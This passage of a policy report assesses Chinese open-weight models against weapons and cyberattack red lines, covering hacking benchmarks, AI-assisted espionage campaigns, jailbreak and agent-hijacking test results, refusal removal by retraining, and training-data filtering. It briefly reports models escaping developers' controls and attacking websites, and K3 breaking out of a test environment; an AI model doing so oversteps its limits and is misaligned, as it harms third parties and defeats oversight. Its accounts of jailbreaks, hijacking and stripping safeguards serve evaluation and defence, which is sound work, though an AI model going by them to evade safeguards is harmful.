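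The measured lag also depends on the kind of hacking test. Both open models did worse on the cyber range than on the narrow tasks. V4-Pro didn't get as far on "The Last Ones" as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best hacking model even when it was new. By that measure V4-Pro was at least seven months behind, so the estimate of four to seven months slightly understates its lag. UK AISI considers the cyber range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

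Open-weight models can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. The leading closed models improved sharply in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. UK AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open-weight models would make the same jump. GLM-5.3 made that jump on ExploitBench in August, four months after Mythos Preview. By then, the best American models had moved further ahead.

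In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that hacking abilities like those of the most advanced closed models would be widely available within the year. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that their statement doesn't cite any classified evidence. GLM-5.3 came out about two months later, and the ExploitBench results suggest the agencies were right.

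The agencies mainly advised organisations to get basic security right, for example by installing security updates faster and disconnecting systems that don't need the internet. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) also recommends better security. He thinks governments should put their effort there because he considers it an "unwinnable battle" to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. His argument is persuasive for abilities that people can already download, but weaker for the next model, because even a few months' delay gives defenders time to follow the agencies' advice.

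### DeepSeek in real attacks

The most detailed evidence of real use is *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike reported that a group of hackers linked to China, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used a DeepSeek model and a second commercial model in a large spying campaign.

The hackers attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, nuclear energy and finance, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

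It is less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140, but this figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

The hackers used ARTEX, a freely available program that gives a language model hacking tools and lets several copies of the model divide up an attack and keep a shared record of what they learn. A human operator picked the targets and set the goals, and the model chose which commands to run, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The operator also gave instructions in Chinese at decision points and, in an attack on one Greek government body, supplied stolen data that the model needed to get in.

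The techniques were familiar, but the model made the work much faster. A CrowdStrike executive told CyberScoop that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could enter more than 1,500. One person could therefore attack many organisations at once.

It was also cheap. The planning part of one intrusion used about 1.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. If the model was V4-Pro, that would have cost between about $20 and $2,400 at DeepSeek's May prices, depending on how much text the service could reuse from earlier requests. On UK AISI's range, a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

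Cost probably explains why the most capable models aren't the ones hackers use most. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 had not yet recorded an attack involving Kimi K3, which its researchers thought was too expensive to run. They said hackers preferred DeepSeek because it was cheap, fairly powerful and lightly restricted. According to TeamT5, state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, though this doesn't prove that AI caused the whole increase.

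Other groups have used ARTEX. Microsoft found one group that often gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate.

It is hard to say how much open weights contributed in these cases. Help Net Security and iTnews don't report whether Vapor Panda ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model or paid for DeepSeek's own service, which the company could have cut off. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it also works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Uren describes a young man in Ethiopia with questionable skills who hacked at least 14 companies using two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that the companies had authorised the work, and they rarely objected. Uren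 thinks an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 could now do the same job. Open weights may therefore matter most as a substitute for closed models, because no company can cut off access to a downloaded copy.

The Ethiopian case also suggests that AI gives beginners real help with hacking, whereas the laboratory trial did not find that it gave them real help with biology. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when customers take the threat seriously.

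### Autonomy and serious loss

K3 on the range and GLM-5.3 in Irregular's scenarios each completed a long attack without further help after being given a goal. But "The Last Ones" starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. In a real campaign that Kaspersky described, people gained access by hand and then let an AI model take over. Kaspersky's findings don't identify the model. The simulations therefore don't show that a Chinese model can carry out every stage of an attack, from gaining access to doing the damage.

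Vapor Panda's attacks weren't autonomous, because the operator kept giving instructions. Google's threat researchers said in October that they had no evidence of hackers running fully autonomous attacks. Autonomous attacks can happen by accident, though. Ding and Anderson report that American models escaped their developers' controls over the summer and attacked other organisations' websites. K3 also broke out of a UK AISI test environment, but it didn't try to break into any other company's site.

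The clearest evidence of serious harm comes from attacks that people directed. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* describes another campaign involving ARTEX, in which an unknown attacker stole data from South Korean financial organisations. Vapor Panda's operator read a Greek government body's email. Neither report gives a figure for financial losses, so it isn't certain that the losses were "serious". But the Beijing clause also covers "equivalent harm", and breaking into foreign ministries would reasonably count.

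A single attack has to meet both conditions, and none of these clearly does. But the clause covers what a system can do, so a model can cross the line before any disaster happens. If ruining a small company by taking over its network counts as serious, K3 had probably reached the line by July 2026, at least for badly defended networks that someone had already entered. If "serious" means a loss that would matter to a bank or a power company, these tests can't show whether any Chinese model has reached the line, because their simulated networks were too small and nobody was defending them.

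## Do the models' safeguards survive open release?

Most safeguards don't survive open release. A company's filters, monitoring and account bans don't carry over to downloaded copies of its model, and users can cheaply remove the refusals trained into the weights. The one safeguard that has held up reasonably well in experiments is leaving hazardous material out of the training data. This has worked for biology in small models, but there is little reason to expect it to work for hacking.

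### What comes with a download

CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, mainly trained refusals, from the system-level safeguards a company places around a model: filters, account bans, and monitoring for suspicious patterns in a customer's requests over time.

UK AISI points out that system-level safeguards depend on controlling access, so nobody can apply them to every copy of a model once its weights are public. A developer could publish its filters with the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider this worthwhile but note that users can trivially switch the filters off. Someone planning an attack would do so, although a user such as a hospital would probably leave them on.

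Companies that host open-weight models can still filter requests and ban customers. But each host sets its own rules, and a customer banned by one can move to another.

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download. Developers usually add them late in training by rewarding the model for declining harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes such late training as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain. Someone can therefore remove the refusals by retraining the model to comply, without having to teach it any biology.

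Removing an open-weight model's safeguards takes little work. Researchers have tried to build refusals that resist retraining, but O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred training steps or fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.) In the team's tests, even fine-tuning protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled the added protection.

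Most people who want an unrestricted model can download one instead of retraining one themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports thousands of versions of open-weight models on Hugging Face labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed the refusals. These include hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Retraining a model as large as K3 requires a lot of hardware, but only one person or group has to do it before everyone else can download the result. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss showed that a model can lose nearly all its refusals and keep its general abilities.

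### How DeepSeek's refusals held up

Many published tests try to get past a model's refusals with prompts, without changing the weights. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

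CAISI tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service played no part. It couldn't have tested GPT-5 and Opus 4 this way, because their weights aren't public. A separate result for gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, would help explain DeepSeek's poor result, but CAISI's announcement gives only one combined figure for the American models. If gpt-oss resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5, DeepSeek's result must have come mainly from how it trained its models. If gpt-oss did much worse, the missing filters would be a likelier explanation.

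"Responded to" is also a loose measure, because a model can respond with something useless. CAISI's 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 scored compliance and detail separately. They used 30 malicious hacking requests and 30 public jailbreaks, and the most effective of the jailbreaks tended to make the model's answers less detailed. The 94% figure for R1-0528 shows that its refusals were weak, but it doesn't measure how much a malicious user would have learned.

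The 2025 evaluation also covered agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document make a model act against its user's interests. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Hijacking mainly endangers DeepSeek's own users, so it has little to do with the weapons red line, but the result is consistent with DeepSeek having put little effort into security. Other Chinese developers have since done better. None of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded.

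DeepSeek's next flagship, V4-Pro, looked safer at first. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that in May tests for FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, the model refused every direct request for help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. By contrast, Amodei had complained in early 2025 that DeepSeek's model had no blocks at all.

The testers tried three jailbreaks, which got past the refusals 98% to 100% of the time in every subject. None required expertise in machine learning, and the most time-consuming took an attacker about two and a half hours. The quickest took 15 minutes because someone had already published it for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. DeepSeek had either not tried to fix a publicly known weakness or had tried and failed.

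The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas GLM-5.2's answers tended to get worse. This matters more than the success rate, because a jailbreak that makes a model less competent is not much use to an attacker. Struppek and colleagues don't state how many requests they used or how they graded the answers, so the difference between 98% and 100% may mean nothing. But the overall result is too lopsided to depend on these details.

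The FAR.AI team ran its attacks through DeepSeek's own paid service and didn't use the downloadable weights, so openness didn't cause this failure. DeepSeek could have blocked the attacks on its service with filters outside the model, but it couldn't add those filters to copies people had already downloaded.

UK AISI had even less trouble when it tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro on hacking, and called the testing "largely unimpeded by safeguards". It reports that V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, usually one that involved working out how an existing program works, but that these refusals did not prevent the testing. Like the dual-use biology tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused, the hacking tasks presumably looked like ordinary work.

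### Closed models get jailbroken too

Defenders of open release can fairly object that closed models have the same problem. A comparison of four closed models, published by FAR.AI in July 2026, supports them. Its researchers built a toolkit that automatically combines known kinds of jailbreak, sent the models several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

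The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says researchers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The report estimates that jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol this way would probably cost more than $14,200, if it is possible at all.

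These prices measure how hard it is to find an attack with FAR.AI's tools. A skilled attacker would do better, and the researchers held some attacks back. They tested no Chinese model, so the prices can't be compared with the V4-Pro results, which come from a different test. Still, keeping the weights private doesn't make a model safe. In July 2026, someone with $58 could have gotten dangerous answers from Grok, and withholding a Chinese model of similar ability would not have stopped them.

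Open models compare less well when it comes to fixing these weaknesses. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. The safeguards it lists include refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and monitors that check the model's reasoning before it replies. Google and xAI can adopt all of these, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can rely only on refusal training, which users can remove.

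Closed developers do make such repairs. FAR.AI writes in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its tests led OpenAI and Google to fix problems in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok has also improved. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested whether Grok 4.6 would refuse dangerous biological tasks disguised as routine research while still helping with genuine research. The version xAI was serving after launch did significantly better than the versions LatchBio had tested earlier, and better than any other model it had tried. The test is small, with 46 disguised tasks according to xAI, and it doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

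A closed developer can also withdraw a bad version. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which outside testers found flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Monitoring makes attacks on closed models riskier for the attacker. Searching for a jailbreak produces many failed requests, and the company can notice them and close the account. Monitoring doesn't always work, as the case of Uren's hacker in Ethiopia shows. But his requests at least passed through the developers' systems, where somebody could have spotted them.

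An attacker may have to find a new jailbreak each time the developer repairs a closed model, whereas one person can pay to retrain an open-weight model once and the result keeps working indefinitely.

A closed model with weak safeguards may be no safer at a given time than an open one. The advantage of keeping the weights private is that the developer can still strengthen the safeguards, which helps only if the developer does so.

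### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Retraining removes refusals so easily because the model still has the hazardous knowledge. Developers can keep a model from learning it by removing hazardous documents from the training data before training, a method known as data filtering. Someone who wants to restore the knowledge then has to find suitable texts and train the model on them.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI and UK AISI, ran the most thorough public test for biology. Their filter works in two stages because reading hundreds of millions of documents closely would be too expensive. It first searches each document for listed terms such as "pathogen". About 92% contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small AI model trained on expert-labelled examples then checks the rest and selects which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing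 power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the keyword search.

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. It tested them on the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark of harmless knowledge related to weapons. The original questions were too easy to guess, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version in which the model couldn't see the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. In subjects other than biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

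The researchers then retrained the models as an attacker might, using about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this, while less than a tenth as much retraining defeated protections added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

This is good evidence that filtering stops casual tampering, but weaker evidence that it would stop a serious attacker. The retraining was the most extensive the team could find in comparable published work, but took only 17 hours on two AI chips, which a hobbyist could afford to rent. OpenAI imagined an attacker with a budget in the millions. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make that retraining expensive.

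Filtered models can still use dangerous information that someone gives them. They answered questions well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Another technique, circuit breaking, prevented this by disrupting the model's processing of harmful material, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, since a person who can find the document can read it. That seems too optimistic, because a novice may find a paper and not understand it, and language models are good at explaining difficult papers.

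The team also tried teaching the models false biology on top of the filtering. This failed and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested another approach that seems more promising. It combined data filtering with training steps that made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, using medical knowledge as the test case. To restore a one-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as they would have needed after filtering alone. The trade-off between this protection and the model's other knowledge improved as the models got larger. But K3 is about 2,800 times the size of that model and 400 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models, so the results may not carry over.

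Filtering has also failed at least once on a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to Casper and colleagues. They suspect that the outcome depends on how a developer filters. In the research they reviewed, removing whole fields of science or engineering gave lasting protection, but removing niche topics did not. The London signatories wanted developers to remove only the most dangerous biological knowledge. Protection from such a narrow filter might not last, but removing more would make the model less useful to biologists.

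A closed developer can partly avoid this problem by keeping a second version for approved users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that a developer could add the filtered material back fairly efficiently, though the same work would be quite expensive for an attacker. An open-weight developer could also publish the filtered version and offer the full one only through its own service.

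Some developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of Evo 2, which works with genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Other researchers later improved some of its hazardous abilities by retraining it on the excluded data. It is unclear how much the filtering achieved, because nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed.

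Chinese companies should already be familiar with data filtering. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse AI safety techniques, cites a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese developers use keyword lists to filter "problematic" information out of their data. A biology filter needs different lists and expert advice, but it would take little computing power.

### Why filtering is harder for hacking

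Dangerous biology is fairly distinct from other knowledge, so a model can write good software, translate contracts and solve equations without having read about dangerous viruses. But hacking draws on the same knowledge as programming. A model has to understand how a program manages memory or checks a password whether it is exploiting a flaw or repairing one. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem for data filtering.

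A developer could remove only the texts about writing exploits from the training data, but a capable model might work out much of what was missing. This looks likely because Z.ai was surprised by how fast GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew during additional training. A model can also practise hacking more easily than laboratory work, because it can run an exploit, see whether it works and try again. An attacker can therefore retrain it without many documents.

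However, if The Decoder is right that K3 was weak at hacking because its training data lacked good examples, leaving such examples out does hold a model back for a while. Moonshot also reportedly reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. To find out whether that reduction lasts, someone would have to retrain the published model on hacking tasks and test it again.

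## What do Chinese laboratories and safety institutes find when they test the models?

Chinese testers have found much the same weakness as Western ones. The models know a great deal about dangerous biology and chemistry, and many of them, especially the Chinese ones, readily share it. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, concluded that none of 18 Chinese and Western models had crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most of them had passed its early-warning level for biological and chemical weapons. Its February 2026 update covered hacking and made no changes on biology and chemistry. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, joined Z.ai in advising developers not to publish the weights of a model that has crossed a red line.

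### The Shanghai framework

The laboratory judges models against the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it published with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework is not binding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the two organisations meant it as an example for developers to follow.

The framework sorts models into three zones. A green-zone model poses a manageable risk, so its developer can deploy it as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model has crossed a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and its developer should strengthen protections and control access. In the red zone, developers should suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), published three months after the Venice statement, had already proposed a yellow line that works like the statement's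 early-warning thresholds.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes one of the framework's biological red lines as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This is stricter than the signed Beijing clause, because it covers obtaining an agent as well as designing a weapon and doesn't require the help to be substantial. Taken literally, it would apply to a model that saved a novice a week of library research, so the laboratory must have a larger effect in mind. For cyberattacks, Shanghai AI Lab describes the red line as the capacity to cause real-world destruction. This is looser than the Beijing clause, which would also cover a large enough theft from a bank.

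A model's zone depends on where people use it (the deployment environment), who or what could cause harm (the threat source) and what the model can do (the enabling capability). In its biology tests, Shanghai AI Lab took the environment to mean an attacker's resources, from a novice with basic equipment at home to a group with hundreds of researchers. The threats ranged from obtaining a known agent to developing a new one. The capabilities were scientific knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment had failed. The lab cites experts who expect help with failed experiments to matter a good deal to novices, and expert-level knowledge to matter more to people with some training.

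Publishing a model's weights changes the environment it is used in but not its capability, so the same model could be in the green zone as a closed service and in the yellow zone as a download.

### Biology and chemistry in July 2025

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight were open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the other ten came from Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models answered questions from public benchmarks without tools, and the testers left the models' refusal behavior in place.

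The table shows six of the models. BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find an error planted in a laboratory procedure. SOSBench consists of realistic requests for hazardous help, and HarmfulQA of openly dangerous questions.

| Model | WMDP biology, correct | BioLP-Bench, errors found | SOSBench biology, refused | HarmfulQA chemistry, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
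| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 86.3% | 20.9% | 50.4% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% | 18.9% | 19.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.1% | 30.3% | 95.6% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 37.0% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 87.7% | 45.1% | 74.8% | 45.4% |
| Human experts | 60.5% | 38.4% | | |

The models differed little in knowledge. All 18 beat the experts on the WMDP biology questions, including a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that scored 73.5%. But the expert score is a weak baseline because it comes from two people working without reference material.

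BioLP-Bench is harder than ProtocolQA because the model has to describe the mistake instead of choosing from a list of answers. DeepSeek R1-0528 found about half as many errors as the experts did on BioLP-Bench, but scored 76.9% on ProtocolQA, close to the experts' 79%. Someone whose experiment has failed doesn't get a list of possible causes, so BioLP-Bench is probably the better measure of how much R1-0528 could help in a laboratory.

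The models differed far more in how often they refused than in how much they knew. In biology, the DeepSeek and Qwen models refused fewer of the SOSBench requests than the American models in the table, often by a wide margin. In chemistry, only Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of Meta's models in the test, refused more than half of the openly dangerous questions. GPT-4o refused only 10.4%. The models also knew chemistry. R1-0528 answered 78.9% of the WMDP chemistry questions correctly, compared with 43.3% for experts. These are among the few published results on chemical weapons alone, and they suggest that developers in both countries had paid less attention to chemistry than to biology.

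### Where the yellow lines fall

Shanghai AI Lab combined such results into safety scores, where lower means more dangerous, and proposed a yellow line for each. The score for biological knowledge is the average of four percentages: wrong answers on WMDP, wrong answers on a test of whether proteins are toxic, and refusals on two sets of harmful requests. A model with expert-level knowledge that refused 80% of both sets would score about 55%, and the laboratory put the line there. R1-0528's percentages were 13.7%, 11.6%, 84.5% and 50.4%, which average 40%, below the line.

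The scores for R1-0528 and the counts in the table follow from the laboratory's formulas and published results.

| Subject | Yellow line | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Models on the safe side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | 55% | 40% | 2 of 18 |
| Chemical knowledge | 51.3% | 39% | 1 of 18 |
| Finding errors in biology procedures | 41.3% | 51% | 18 of 18 |

On these figures, most of the models had crossed both knowledge lines. But Shanghai AI Lab wrote only that it couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models, because the lines were preliminary and needed to be supported by a detailed study of real threats. It also cited earlier trials in which models gave people no significant help beyond what the internet offered, even though a model of that time could answer 60% to 75% of the WMDP questions. o4-mini came closest to the line for finding errors, with 45%, and the laboratory thought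 more skilful prompting might already push some models over it.

The knowledge scores give credit for refusals, which is a flaw for open-weight models because users can remove the refusals. If someone retrains a model to refuse nothing, two of the four percentages in the biology score fall to zero, and the average can't exceed 50% even if the model gets every question wrong. Every open-weight model would therefore cross the 55% line, however little it knew. To apply the yellow line to a downloadable model, a developer would have to drop refusals from the score and set a new line for knowledge alone, preferably on a harder test than WMDP.

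The conclusion that no model had crossed a red line rests on less evidence than the yellow-line judgements do. The tests gave no sign of a crossing, but they couldn't have detected one. Nobody gave the red lines a score. For cyberattacks, the laboratory wrote that existing benchmarks aren't comprehensive or realistic enough to judge the red line, and that security experts should make the final decision. For biology, it had no trials with human volunteers.

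### Hacking, July 2025 and February 2026

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab found that the models it tested were far from able to carry out a damaging cyberattack. It used CyBench, a set of isolated hacking challenges, and PACEbench, which simulates attacks on websites and small networks. Most models solved only CyBench challenges that had taken the fastest human team less than 11 minutes. On PACEbench, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the early stages of a chained attack but couldn't move from the first machine to the next.

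All the models stayed on the safe side of the proposed yellow lines, which were a safety score of 0.6 on CyBench and 0.5 on PACEbench. In the report's abstract, the laboratory states that none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. It is more cautious in the chapter on cyberattacks, where it doesn't rule out a crossing, so the statement in the abstract probably describes only the scores. The laboratory also found that newer models were getting worse safety scores on cyberattacks.

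Version 1.5 of the report, dated 15 February 2026, updated five subjects: cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Shanghai AI Lab attributed the update to rapid progress in AI and the spread of open models, which by late 2025 handled about a third of the text passing through the marketplace OpenRouter. Both reasons apply equally to biology and chemistry, where the laboratory's results still come from models from the first half of 2025.

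The hacking test grew to 32 challenges. In 17 of them, the model attacks one machine with one known flaw. Seven involve several machines, some without flaws, so the model has to find the right target. Five require a chain of attacks, and three protect the target with a firewall that blocks suspicious requests. A model gets five attempts at each challenge, and its total score is a weighted average with a maximum of 1.

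| Model | Weights | PACEbench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-Max | Closed | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | Closed | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Open | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Open | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | Open | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 0.012 |

The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, scored half as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but slightly higher than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The list has no DeepSeek model, though hackers seem to favour DeepSeek.

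According to the report's text, no model got past any of the three firewalls, but the published scores show one success each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. The totals include those successes, so an error in a single column seems unlikely. The text repeats much of the 2025 version, and this claim may be left over from it. The discrepancy matters because UK AISI's range has no defences, so a free Chinese model that could get past a well-maintained firewall would be new evidence. Until the laboratory explains the discrepancy, the result is weak evidence.

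Shanghai AI Lab also wrote that no model could complete an attack from beginning to end. Five months later, Kimi K3 did so once in ten attempts on UK AISI's range. The two tests differ, and the K2 version in the Shanghai test was much weaker than K3, but the Shanghai finding no longer describes Chinese open-weight models.

In another experiment in the February report, on defence, one AI agent attacked a system and reported the flaws it found, and another tried to repair them without breaking the service. Shanghai AI Lab proposes repeating this cycle to strengthen systems before real attackers reach them. The same open-weight models could do this work for an organisation that can't send its code to an outside company.

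### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI set up a platform that follows models over time, because a single report goes out of date quickly. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* gives the platform's first results, for the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers 15 developers in China and abroad and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score based on benchmarks, and tracks a risk index for each kind of risk.

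The highest risk index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology and 17% for chemistry. These figures track the riskiest model so far, so a safer new model can't lower them, and they don't describe the average model.

OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk in every subject throughout the year. The risk indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while Tencent's Hunyuan models became considerably riskier in biology. DeepSeek's falling risk is consistent with FAR.AI's later tests, in which V4-Pro refused more firmly, though jailbreaks still overcame its refusals. Concordia AI's tests with 31 jailbreak methods showed a similar weakness in most companies' models. Only the GPT and Claude families scored above 80 out of 100 every time.

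Models across the industry were poor at refusing harmful requests. In biology, 15% of models refused more than four fifths of the SOSBench requests, while 35% refused less than one fifth. In chemistry, 30% of models refused more than four fifths, and Concordia AI saw little improvement over the year.

Concordia AI found open-weight and closed models about equally capable and equally safe overall, except that open-weight models scored notably lower in biology. The best models were mostly closed. As in the Shanghai tests, though, the safety finding holds only if nobody has removed the open models' refusals.

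The best CyBench score on the platform rose from 25% to 40% within a year. The Shanghai laboratory's yellow line for CyBench is a safety score of 0.6. If that score is the share of challenges a model fails, just as the laboratory's biology scores are based on errors, a model reaches the line by solving 40%. In that case, the best model reached it within about three months of the report that found every model on the safe side. Concordia AI's summary doesn't name the model, so it may well have been a closed American one.

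Other Chinese institutes have begun similar work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, introduced a benchmark for frontier risks. Zeng Yi, who signed the Beijing red lines, is a co-author.

### What the developers disclose

DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the November 2026 guidance by Concordia AI and Z.ai, cites the paper as an example of good practice. It also draws a warning from the paper that better reasoning makes misuse more feasible if a model is vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that further training by users can weaken the model's protections. DeepSeek had released R1's weights eight months before the paper came out, so peer review couldn't have influenced that decision.

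Other disclosures have been uneven. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation and left the testing to outsiders. Z.ai had published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2 when CAISI tested it, but was more open about GLM-5.3's unexpected gains in hacking.

The new *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sets a higher standard. It recommends that developers retrain a model for harmful purposes before publishing its weights and measure what it can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Outside auditors should have full access to the weights. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the training method or the tools a model can use, and publish detailed results. Z.ai put its name to the framework three months after releasing GLM-5.3, so its next flagship model will show whether it follows its own recommendations.

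### Chinese and Western results on the same model

DeepSeek R1-0528 allows the best comparison, because Shanghai AI Lab, OpenAI and CAISI all tested it between July and September 2025. Their findings on refusals broadly agree. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, which used no jailbreak, the model refused 84.5% of openly dangerous biology questions but only half of the more realistic requests. With CAISI's jailbreak, it responded to nearly all malicious requests. This agreement makes CAISI's finding harder to dismiss as politically motivated, because a Chinese institute has no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of Chinese models.

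The results on R1-0528's biological ability seem to conflict. In Shanghai, the model nearly matched the experts on ProtocolQA. At OpenAI, an altered gpt-oss scored slightly higher than R1-0528 on a test of the same name, yet OpenAI's researchers judged gpt-oss well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The two teams presumably used different versions of the test, since they reported different expert scores, 79% in Shanghai and 54% at OpenAI. BioLP-Bench, which requires the model to describe the error without a list of answers, supports OpenAI's lower assessment of R1-0528.

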